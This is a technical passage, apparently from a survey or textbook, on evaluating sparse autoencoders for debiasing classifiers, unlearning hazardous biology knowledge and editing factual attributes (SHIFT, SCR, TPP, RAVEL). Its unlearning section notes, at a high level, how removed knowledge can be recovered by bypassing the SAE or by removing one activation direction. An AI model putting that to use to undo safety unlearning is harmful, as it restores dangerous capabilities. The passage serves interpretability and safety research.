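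$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m(x \mid h_i = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\,(0 - h_i)$$

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent. The approximation on the right needs only gradients, which take much less compute. The researchers combined gradients from ten points between the latent's value and zero to improve accuracy.

They found 67 latents with an effect above their threshold and inspected each by hand, looking at the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Many of the 67 detected gendered pronouns or names. Zeroing the 55 gave the result in the fifth row of the table.

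| Method | Profession accuracy (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy on worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating 55 latents chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining the probe | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
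| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

A classifier that ignored gender would match the gender label about half the time. The concept bottleneck probe is a baseline whose only inputs are a biography's similarities to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The methods in the two rows "chosen with labels" used the gender labels of the balanced set, which are not available to SHIFT. Even so, the hand-picked latents did as well as the label-picked ones on average and better on the worst group. The researchers also planned to pick neurons by hand, but gave up because almost none made sense to them.

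Retraining used the original biased biographies, in which gender and profession predict the label equally well. The new probe could have learned gender again if gender had still been easy to read from the activations. It agreed with gender only 52.0% of the time, which suggests that the ablation removed most of the gender information a linear probe could use, rather than only disrupting the old probe.

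SHIFT doesn't require the person inspecting the latents to know in advance what the unwanted signal is. It also needs no labelled examples that separate gender from profession, whereas established methods for erasing a concept from activations do. Supervised baselines are therefore unavailable under SHIFT's conditions, so the dictionary has a better chance of being adequate for this purpose than in the probing experiments.

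The biographies turned out to be an easy case. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that switching off only 10 of the 55 latents gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% accuracy on the worst group. These 10 came from the SAE on the model's embeddings, where the model has not yet used any context. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies was also enough to train an unbiased classifier. The post attributes these results to the dataset being too simple and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. That seems fair, but the dataset leaves SHIFT's main advantage largely untested. Anyone who already suspects gender can use a word list, so SHIFT would be most useful where nobody suspects the unwanted signal or where it cannot be reduced to a few words.

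### Spurious correlation removal

Inspecting dozens of latents by hand is too slow for comparing hundreds of dictionaries. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) first replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each latent related to gender and to profession. Its agreement with hand labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores with and without the language model's filtering had a correlation of 0.81, and SAEBench uses the simpler version without it. The test is now known as spurious correlation removal (SCR).

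The experimenter trains a classifier on biased data, as in SHIFT, and trains a second probe to predict the unwanted attribute, such as gender. Each latent then gets an attribution score:

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot p)\,\big(\bar h_i^{+} - \bar h_i^{-}\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $p$ is the gender probe's weight vector, and $\bar h_i^{+}$ and $\bar h_i^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on texts about the two genders. The first factor is how much the probe's logit changes per unit of the latent's activation. The second is how much more the latent fires for one gender than the other. Since the probe is linear, $I_i$ is exactly how much zeroing the latent would shrink the gap between the probe's average logits for the two genders.

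Suppose one latent has a first factor of 0.5 and average activations of 2.0 for one gender and 0.2 for the other, so its score is 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. Another latent points more strongly along the probe's direction, with a first factor of 0.8, but its average activations are almost equal, at 3.0 and 2.9. Its score is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the rule doesn't select it.

SCR takes the $n$ latents with the largest absolute scores, sets them to zero, adds the original reconstruction error back, and runs the biased classifier on the balanced set. The final score is

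$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. If accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.77 and the unbiased probe reaches 0.92, the score is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. The ablation has achieved half of the possible improvement. If it had damaged profession information as well and accuracy had fallen to 0.56, the score would be −0.2.

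Putting the SHIFT results into this formula gives 0.86 for the hand-picked latents and 0.44 for the label-picked neurons. These values are not directly comparable with SCR scores, because SHIFT removed latents at many points in the model and SCR uses a single SAE.

SAEBench runs SCR on four pairs of professions, where the unwanted attribute is gender, and four pairs of product categories, where it is the sentiment of the review. It tries values of $n$ from 5 to 500. Karvonen and colleagues focus on $n = 20$ because a person could still look through that many latents.

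SHIFT was distinctive because it didn't need gender labels, but the automated version uses them to select latents. Someone who has those labels could apply an ordinary concept-erasure method to the activations without a dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) say that they were trying only to turn the task into a measure of SAE quality, not to improve on those methods. SCR scores can therefore help to compare dictionaries, but they don't establish that any of the dictionaries is a good way to debias a classifier.

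### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels each. A related metric, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), works on any dataset that sorts texts into classes. For TPP, SAEBench uses five professions and five product categories as classes.

The experimenter trains a separate yes-or-no probe for each class. For class $i$, the experimenter selects the latents with the highest attribution scores for that class's probe. This time the sign matters, because only latents that push the probe towards the class should count. The experimenter zeroes these latents and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. With $A_j$ for the accuracy of probe $j$ before ablation and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$,

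$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The formula printed in SAEBench subtracts in the opposite order, which would make a successful removal negative. Counting losses as positive matches the way researchers report the scores. Here is an invented example with three classes, showing the accuracy each probe loses:

| Latents zeroed | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
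|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Attorney | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Dentist | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

On average, the target probes, on the diagonal, lose 0.20 and the others lose 0.03, so the score is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The larger off-diagonal losses between accountants and attorneys suggest that the dictionary represents the two professions partly with the same latents, perhaps ones for office work.

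A TPP of 0.17 and an SCR of 0.17 are on different scales. A perfect SCR is 1. If half the test texts belong to the class, a probe with an accuracy of 0.95 can lose only 0.45 before it is no better than guessing, so perfect removal would give a TPP of about 0.45.

### Completeness and isolation

Karvonen and colleagues designed both scores around two properties, completeness and isolation. A dictionary is complete for a concept if a small set of latents captures all of it, and it isolates concepts if different latents capture different ones. The diagonal of the table above mostly reflects completeness, and the other entries reflect isolation. The TPP score combines the two properties, so a low score may not show which one is lacking. A dictionary with target losses of 0.40 and other losses of 0.23 would also score 0.17, but switching off its latents would remove much more of each target concept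 and do much more damage to the others.

Zero ablation tests completeness more strictly than steering does. Suppose five latents each contribute 1 to a probe's output for gender, and the probe answers "female" when the total is above 0.5. Zeroing two of them lowers the total from 5 to 3, which doesn't change the answer. The answer changes only if the experimenter zeroes all five. With steering, the experimenter can flip the answer by making one latent contribute −5, since the total becomes 4 − 5 = −1. Zeroing a latent removes only its own contribution, but a large negative value can outweigh the contributions of the others. Successful steering therefore shows that a latent can influence the concept, but the dictionary might still spread that concept over many other latents.

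### Unlearning

Unlearning means trying to remove a language model's knowledge of one subject while keeping the rest. SAE-based unlearning starts from a forget set, which is text about the unwanted subject, and a retain set of ordinary text. The experimenter measures how often each latent fires on each set, drops the latents that fire too often on the retain set, ranks the others by how often they fire on the forget set, and keeps the top few. If the limit on the retain set is 1% of tokens, a latent that fires on 6% of the forget set and 0.5% of the retain set stays in the ranking, while a latent for commas that fires on 8% and 7% is dropped.

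While the model runs, the chosen latents are clamped, meaning that they take a fixed negative value whenever they would have fired:

$$h_i' = \begin{cases} -c & \text{if } h_i > 0 \text{ and latent } i \text{ is selected} \\ h_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Success requires two measurements: how many questions on the unwanted subject the model still answers, and how much it has lost on unrelated subjects.

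In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma chat models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Guessing gets a quarter of such questions right on average, so they kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for the older model. They checked for damage by testing the models on questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing, and by measuring their loss when predicting ordinary web text.

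The first experiment used one latent, which fired on text about natural selection and adaptation, and one question on a related topic. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15 the probability of the right answer fell, and at around −20 the model gave one particular wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Up to that point, the loss on web text had barely risen. Clamping randomly chosen latents that also fired on the question either had no effect or did a lot of damage elsewhere.

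Setting the latent to zero failed to remove the knowledge, which suggests that this latent did not contain the knowledge by itself and that clamping worked more like steering than deletion. The model's confident wrong answer also suggests this. Farrell and colleagues distinguish destroying knowledge, after which a model should guess, from replacing it with something false, after which the model should be consistently wrong. They found it unclear which is easier or more desirable. Either might be enough for someone who only wants to prevent correct answers.

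They then clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents in the newer model and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains the model's weights to distort its activations on the forget set while keeping them the same on ordinary text. Both methods could reduce accuracy on the biology questions to similar levels. The SAE method lowered accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but raised the loss on web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that its side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either SAEs or the way of intervening on them would have to improve a good deal for the method to be competitive.

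RMU may not remove knowledge cleanly either. The older model chose option "A" on 62% of the biology questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. Farrell and colleagues cite work by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered much of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations.

In this method, a latent both detects the subject and supplies a direction to push along. Farrell and colleagues separated these roles in a control experiment, using the selected latents to decide when to intervene but pushing along the decoder directions of other latents chosen at random. This made unlearning much less effective in the newer model, so the particular directions mattered there. In the older model, random directions worked just as well, apparently because the selected latents were useful only for detecting biology and a large push in almost any direction was enough to spoil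 the answer.

Some of the measured loss of knowledge could be a loss of skill at picking likely-looking options. The longest option is correct in 42% of the questions, and the older model could answer 39 of its 172 questions correctly without seeing the question, whatever the order of the options. The method also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the SAE and get the knowledge back. At most, it can protect a model that users reach only through a company's servers.

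SAEBench scores this experiment by trying 16 combinations of retain-set limit, number of latents and clamping value. It reports the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among the combinations that keep at least 99% accuracy on the unrelated questions. The result depends heavily on the layer. With Gemma Scope SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues got scores near zero at the latest layer they tested in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, regardless of dictionary size, and better scores at earlier layers. A low score may therefore mean that the SAE was at the wrong layer for this task.

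Researchers have kept working on the method. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) states in its title that clamping works, and *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses SAEs to guide changes to a model's internal representations. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (September 2026) intervenes while the model is in use, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (September 2026) uses contrastive SAEs for selective unlearning.

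### Reading a failed removal

If switching off 20 latents leaves a concept in place, the dictionary may have spread the concept over many more. Feature absorption has this effect. For example, switching off the "starts with S" latent would leave the S information in the latent for "short". The attribution rule could easily miss the "short" latent, because it fires on so few texts that its average activation hardly differs between the classes. Many such latents could together keep the concept readable even though each has a low score.

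Ablating more latents helps to test this explanation. Chanin, whose audit found SCR and TPP unreliable at their standard settings, measured SCR on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The score was 0.17 with 10 latents ablated and 0.35 with 500. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR got worse for most designs as dictionaries grew, and that changing the number of ablated latents did not generally reverse this. They suspect that splitting and absorption cause the decline.

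A low score may also result from the rule used to select latents. In the SHIFT experiment, two ways of choosing 55 latents from the same SAEs gave worst-group accuracies of 62.9% and 76.0%. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared rules while trying to reduce demographic bias in Gemma-2-9B without harming its ability to recognise demographic groups. Choosing latents by attribution worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions and preserved the recognition of names. For bias about education, choosing them by correlation was more effective. Farrell and colleagues also tried an attribution rule for unlearning. In one model it worked slightly better than comparing firing rates, but they could not say which rule was best in general. A low score is evidence against a dictionary only to the extent that the experimenter has tried other reasonable ways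 of choosing its latents.

Another possibility is that the concept survives in the reconstruction error. SCR and TPP add this error back after the ablation, so no choice of latents can remove information that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Writing $\epsilon$ for the error, the original activation is $x = W_D h + b_D + \epsilon$. If the experimenter zeroes every latent, the model receives

$$x' = b_D + \epsilon$$

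Since $b_D$ is the same for every text, any success a probe still has at telling the classes apart must come from the error. The error in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues used accounted for 1–15% of the variance, which could carry a lot of information. In the biographies experiment, though, they left the error in place and agreement with gender still fell to 54.0%. Similarly, when they studied how the model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, ablating a few latents eliminated its performance with all the error terms intact, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

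Finally, the network may not represent the two concepts separately. A latent that responds to "maternity ward" could carry information about both gender and profession, and zeroing it would disturb both. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests depend on human guesses about which concepts an SAE should separate. A supervised method can help check such a guess. In the biographies experiment, the classifier trained on balanced data predicted profession with 93.0% accuracy and agreed with gender only 49.4% of the time, so the activations contained a direction for profession that was nearly free of gender. If a dictionary could not separate the two there, the cause would be the dictionary or the way the experimenter chose its latents.

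## Changing one attribute while leaving the others alone

To edit a single fact, an experimenter has to change the model's answer to one question and preserve its answers to related ones. For example, the model might have to answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of such edits. A dictionary with separate latents for France and for the French language should do well on it. If a single latent represents both, an experimenter cannot use it to change the country without also changing the language.

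### Swapping part of Paris for part of Tokyo

RAVEL covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Entities of the same type have the same set of attributes, which for cities are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. Attribute prompts, such as "Paris is in the continent of", are meant to be completed with the value of one attribute. Entity prompts, such as "Tokyo is a large city", mention an entity but don't call for an attribute. Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompts on which the model was most accurate, since an edit is hard to judge if the model already got the fact wrong.

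Suppose the experimenter wants to change the country attribute of Paris. The model processes an attribute prompt about Paris, called the base input, and an entity prompt about Tokyo, called the source input. The experimenter takes the activation at the last token of each city's name and encodes both with the SAE, then replaces the values of chosen latents in the Paris vector with those from the Tokyo vector. The decoder turns the edited vector back into an activation, which replaces the original Paris activation, and the model continues from there to predict the next token.

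Here is an invented example with five latents, in which the experimenter swaps the first two:

| Latent | Paris | Tokyo | Paris after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| French language | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Japanese language | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Capital city | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If these latents are named accurately, the model should now complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" and still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". This operation, an interchange intervention, takes the new values from a real input, so each latent stays within its normal range. The unlearning experiments instead set latents to large negative values.

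### Cause, isolation and disentanglement

RAVEL checks separately whether the edit worked and whether it left everything else alone. For a target attribute $A$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$, with $\hat{y}_A$ for the model's answer about $A$ after the swap,

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\hat{y}_A = A_{\text{source}}\big]$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\hat{y}_B = B_{\text{base}}\big]$$

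$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big]$$

Cause is the share of swaps that give the target attribute its new value. Iso, the isolation score, is the share that leave another attribute at its old value, averaged over the other attributes. Suppose swapping the country latents changes the country in 60% of cases, so Cause is 0.6. The language stays the same in 95% of cases and the continent in 85%, so Iso is 0.9. The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Iso, (0.6 + 0.9)/2 = 0.75.

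An intervention that changes nothing has an Iso near 1 and a Cause near 0, so it scores about 0.5. The baseline for comparison is therefore 0.5. A method can also score well with uneven results. For example, one that always changes the country but also changes the other attributes half the time scores 0.75.

Some of these edits also require contradictory facts. A city's country determines its continent, so a perfect edit would leave the model placing Paris in both Japan and Europe. If the model worked out the continent from the country at a later layer, even an edit to the country alone would also change the continent and lower Iso. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that two attributes may not be fully separable in the model, in which case no method could score 1 on both measures.

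### Methods for choosing what to swap

The swap needs only a way to split an activation into parts and a way to choose which parts carry the attribute, so it doesn't require an SAE. Huang and colleagues compared several such methods.

Principal component analysis (PCA) and SAEs find their parts without labels. To choose which parts to swap, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from them, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and swapped the parts with sizeable weights. A relaxed linear adversarial probe uses attribute labels from the start to find a set of directions whose removal makes the attribute hard for a linear classifier to predict.

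The remaining methods learn from the edits themselves. Their training examples specify what the model should answer after each swap. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which neurons to swap:

$$x' = (1 - g) \odot x_{\text{base}} + g \odot x_{\text{source}}, \qquad g_i = \sigma(m_i / T)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and training adjusts one number $m_i$ for each neuron. The neuron keeps its Paris value if $g_i$ is 0 and takes the Tokyo value if $g_i$ is 1. Values in between make gradient-based training possible. Lowering the temperature $T$ during training pushes every $g_i$ towards 0 or 1.

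Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions and swaps the activation's components along them. If the rows of $W$ are perpendicular directions of length 1,

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + W^\top W (x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a two-neuron activation is $(5, 0)$ for Paris and $(0, 10)$ for Tokyo, and the one learned direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The component along this direction is 3 for Paris and 8 for Tokyo. To change the Paris component from 3 to 8, the edit adds 5 times the direction to the Paris activation, which gives $(8, 4)$. The component in the perpendicular direction stays at −4. Swapping whole neurons could not produce this result, because it can only give $(5, 0)$, $(0, 0)$, $(5, 10)$ or $(0, 10)$.

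Ordinary DBM and DAS train only for Cause, so they have no reason to spare the other attributes. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(B)$$

The first term is the model's loss at predicting the target attribute's new value, and the other terms are its losses at predicting the other attributes' old values. The multi-task versions are called MDBM and MDAS.

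### The 2024 results on Llama2-7B

The first results are for Llama2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Huang and colleagues tested generalisation both to entities absent from the training data and to new prompt templates for familiar entities. The scores are averages over the five entity types.

| Method | Use of labels | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
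| Swap the whole activation | None | 0.405 | 0.395 |
| PCA | To choose components | 0.395 | 0.391 |
| SAE | To choose latents | 0.486 | 0.468 |
| Adversarial probe | To learn directions | 0.488 | 0.509 |
| DBM | Desired answers after swaps | 0.522 | 0.498 |
| MDBM | Desired answers after swaps | 0.537 | 0.539 |
| DAS | Desired answers after swaps | 0.565 | 0.573 |
| MDAS | Desired answers after swaps | 0.601 | 0.656 |

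The SAE scored about the same as doing nothing would. The separate scores for new cities suggest that its latents either rarely changed the target attribute or often changed the others too. Swapping the latents chosen for language changed the language only 5% of the time and preserved the other attributes 92% of the time. Swapping the latents chosen for country changed the country 70% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 40% of the time. MDAS changed the country 66% of the time and preserved the other attributes 83% of the time. For language, its scores were 52% and 86%.

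Huang and colleagues trained this SAE on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each entity type, with 16,384 latents, rather than using a general-purpose SAE. Every swap also introduced the SAE's reconstruction error into the model, whereas the other methods can convert an activation into their coordinates and back without loss. The weak result could therefore come from the dictionary, from its reconstruction errors or from the classifier that chose the latents, since a latent that predicts a city's language well may have little influence on the model's answer.

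None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate country from language or latitude from longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Since the methods train in different ways, their shared failure suggests that the model itself entangles these pairs, at least at the places the researchers examined. As with unlearning, the results also depended on the layer. For the country edit found by MDAS, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

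### SAEBench's version

Karvonen and colleagues included a smaller version of RAVEL in SAEBench. It uses cities, with country, continent and language as attributes, and Nobel laureates, with country of birth, field and gender. The main change is in how the test chooses latents. Instead of a linear classifier, SAEBench trains a multi-task mask like MDBM's, but over latents instead of neurons:

$$h' = (1 - g) \odot h_{\text{base}} + g \odot h_{\text{source}}, \qquad x' = W_D h' + b_D$$

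The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half for Cause and half for Iso, and scored on a separate set of 3,000. The test leaves out the original reconstruction error, which SCR and TPP add back. Karvonen and colleagues found that including it lowered the Cause score and often reduced the Disentangle score by about 0.02, possibly because the error from the Paris activation still contains information about France.

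As an upper reference point, they trained MDAS and a mask together, which scored 0.87. That is far above the 0.656 that MDAS reached on Llama2-7B, but the two tests cover different attributes and use different training procedures, so the gap doesn't reliably measure progress. Of the SAEs trained for the benchmark, the best were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of generality at once. Every newer SAE design in the benchmark beat the basic ReLU SAE.

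Scores also improved as more latents became active. SAEs with an L0 above 400, well beyond the usual range, did unexpectedly well. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into one latent, as in the "blue square" example, so no swap can separate them. Someone who only wants to edit facts might therefore prefer an SAE that is too dense to interpret easily.

### The mask's share of the score

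The learned mask is a supervised method because it is trained on examples of the correct answers. It has one adjustable number for each latent, or about 65,000 for the largest dictionaries in the main SAEBench suite. The test also sets no fixed limit on the number of latents, such as the 20 used in SCR. A high score shows that some combination of latents supports the edit, but that combination may be large and hard to interpret, and people might not have found it without the labels. The score may also be low because training failed to find a good combination, and a mask trained from a different random seed may choose different latents.

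The most direct control is to train the same mask on something other than an SAE. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, did this before SAEBench adopted their way of choosing latents. They tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse, in a small OpenAI model from 2019. After they excluded cities the model didn't know and names longer than one token, 40 cities remained. They trained masks over neurons and over the latents of four public SAEs, and used DAS with a mask as the upper reference point. These are the results for changing the country:

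| What the mask could swap | Country changed, layer 1 | Continent kept, layer 1 | Average, layer 1 | Average, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve outputs and later layers | 86% | 33% | 59% | 44% |
| Apollo SAE, trained to preserve outputs | 84% | 24% | 54% | 44% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% | 64% |
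| DAS directions | 94% | 93% | 94% | 94% |

Only the OpenAI SAE, which uses TopK, did about as well as neurons, and no SAE came close to DAS. The DAS result shows that the activations contain directions that separate country from continent, so the SAEs didn't fail because such directions were missing. The mask could do about as well on neurons, with no dictionary, so the OpenAI SAE's 73% is less of a success than it might have looked without that comparison.

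Even the neuron score may reflect little real separation. The neuron mask swapped 89% of the neurons to change the country and only 12% to change the continent, which is close to swapping everything and swapping nothing. The test had 1,600 swaps for each attribute, the number of possible pairings of 40 cities, so presumably many pairs shared a continent. For those pairs, the continent comes out right whichever neurons are swapped. Swapping nothing can therefore score well above 0.5 on this dataset, so a score of 0.7 is less impressive here than on a test where the two entities always differ.

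Reconstruction errors also lower the score. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced layer 1 activations with the Bloom SAE's reconstructions, without swapping anything, the model kept only about half of its knowledge of the cities, and no choice of latents could have made up for that loss.

Other controls would help isolate the mask's contribution. Training the same mask on a dictionary of random directions would show how much it can achieve by selection alone. An experimenter could also keep the dictionary fixed and compare the mask with a linear classifier, limit the number of latents the mask may swap, or train it on fewer examples. If one SAE's advantage disappeared under a limit of 20 latents, that advantage would have depended on swapping more than 20 at once. Testing on cities left out of the mask's training set, as the original RAVEL does, would show whether the mask had learned something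 about countries in general or only about the cities it was trained on.

For someone who wants to edit countries, the comparison with DAS matters most. The examples that train a mask over latents can also train DAS, and the methods take similar amounts of time. On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues report about 35 seconds per 1,000 examples for the mask methods and 50 seconds for DAS and MDAS with 128 learned directions. The SAEs that Chaudhary and Geiger tested were inadequate for this task by the standard of task-relative adequacy. A dictionary could still be useful if its latents made the edit easier to understand, but the Disentangle score doesn't measure that.

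### A supervised dictionary for indirect objects

RAVEL's attributes seem natural to people, but the model may not organise its knowledge by them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) raise this concern in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* and instead start from a task for which researchers had already studied the model's internal workings in detail. In this task, GPT-2 Small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the indirect object.

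Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found that 26 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, are involved in this prediction. Some detect the repeated name and its position, and others use that information to copy the remaining name. Three attributes are enough to describe the process: the indirect object (IO), the subject (S), and which of the two names comes first (Pos). In the example, IO is Mary, S is John, and the indirect object comes first.

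Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary directly from these attributes, with one vector for each value. For an activation $x$ at one of the relevant heads,

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x]$$

$$\hat{x} = \mathbb{E}[x] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

Mary's vector is the average activation over prompts where Mary is the indirect object, minus the average over all prompts. John's vector is defined the same way. To change the indirect object from John to Mary, the experimenter subtracts John's vector from the activation and adds Mary's. For example, if the overall average is $(2, 2)$ and the averages for John and Mary are $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, their vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. An activation of $(3.5, 2.5)$ then becomes $(2.5, 4.5)$.

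Like an SAE, this supervised dictionary represents each activation as a sum of a few vectors, so the researchers could run the same tests on both. They trained some SAEs only on prompts for this task and others on ordinary web text.

**Approximation.** The researchers replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the indirect object over the subject remained. They also removed the reconstruction, leaving only the average activation and the error, to check that the preference disappeared. Basic SAEs did well when trained on the task's prompts and poorly when trained on web text.

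To test control, the researchers used the activation from a prompt that differed in one attribute as the target of each edit. They removed at most one latent from the original activation and added at most one from the target, choosing the latents that brought the result closest to the target. They counted an edit as accurate if the model predicted the same token as with the real target activation.

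This rule alone would reward a useless dictionary. The dataset has 216 names, so a dictionary of roughly 100,000 latents could have a separate one for every combination of IO, S and Pos. Swapping a single latent would then produce any edit, but it would replace all three attributes at once. To catch this, Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. The share belonging to latent $i$ is

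$$w_i = \frac{h_i d_i \cdot (\hat{x} - b_D)}{\lVert \hat{x} - b_D \rVert^2}$$

where $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The shares sum to 1, so an edit with the one-latent-per-combination dictionary would remove everything and have a magnitude of 1. A good edit is accurate and has a low magnitude.

Basic SAEs were much worse than the supervised dictionary on this test. Two newer designs, Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs, were competitive with it. An SAE whose decoder directions were frozen at their random starting values did significantly worse than a trained one, so the search for the best latents doesn't by itself explain the success of trained SAEs.

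However, the conditions favoured the SAEs. The competitive ones were trained on the task's own prompts, and the TopK SAEs had three active latents, matching the three vectors of the supervised dictionary. The search for latents also had access to the target activation. In a smaller experiment, Makelov and colleagues used TopK SAEs trained on all the pre-training data of a tiny story-writing model. The task was to change which animal or sport a child in the story loved. Editing two to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised vectors.

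To test interpretability, the researchers tried to describe each latent with a set of prompts defined by the attributes, such as all prompts where the indirect object is Mary, and scored the match by F1. Many latents scored above 0.8. When the researchers used these descriptions to choose which latents to edit, instead of using distance to the target, the edits were somewhat less successful. They call the interpretability results exploratory.

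### Different ways to divide the same information

Scores in this study depend on the indirect object task and on the choice of IO, S and Pos as attributes. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they imposed these attributes, which also determine what counts as a correct edit. More than one choice of attributes can succeed, but the choice isn't arbitrary, since some alternatives fail. For example, a dictionary with separate vectors for the first, second and third name in the sentence approximated the model's behaviour poorly.

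One alternative combines each name with its position, so that "Mary as indirect object, coming first" has its own vector. Every reconstruction from the original dictionary is also possible with this one. When the indirect object comes first, for example, the new vectors can be

$$u'_{\text{IO}} = u_{\text{IO}} + \tfrac{1}{2} u_{\text{Pos}}, \qquad u'_{\text{S}} = u_{\text{S}} + \tfrac{1}{2} u_{\text{Pos}}$$

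and their sum is $u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$, exactly as before. When the researchers fitted both dictionaries to real activations, the reconstructions were nearly identical. The approximation test therefore cannot tell which dictionary is right, but editing can favour one of them. Changing the position means replacing one vector in the original dictionary and two in the alternative. If the test allows only one replacement, the alternative fails even though it contains the same information.

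An SAE may divide the names among overlapping latents. Suppose each latent responds to two names and each name activates two latents. Mary would then activate a Mary-or-Alice latent and a Mary-or-Kate latent, which together would identify her. Neither latent would look much like a detector for Mary or point in quite the same direction as the supervised vector. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs resemble this arrangement more than any other they considered, so they let the control test use whichever latents work best instead of requiring a match for each supervised vector. The arrangement can work well for editing names, but it is inconvenient for someone who wants one latent per name.

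They found more extreme splitting for Pos, which has only two values. At one attention head, their SAEs split it into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no clear common meaning. The latents were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so overfitting to one dataset is probably not the whole explanation. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many latents could reach a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cluster. The researchers caution that such splitting doesn't necessarily mean the SAE has failed, since the sparsest description of the activations may not include the two-valued attribute.

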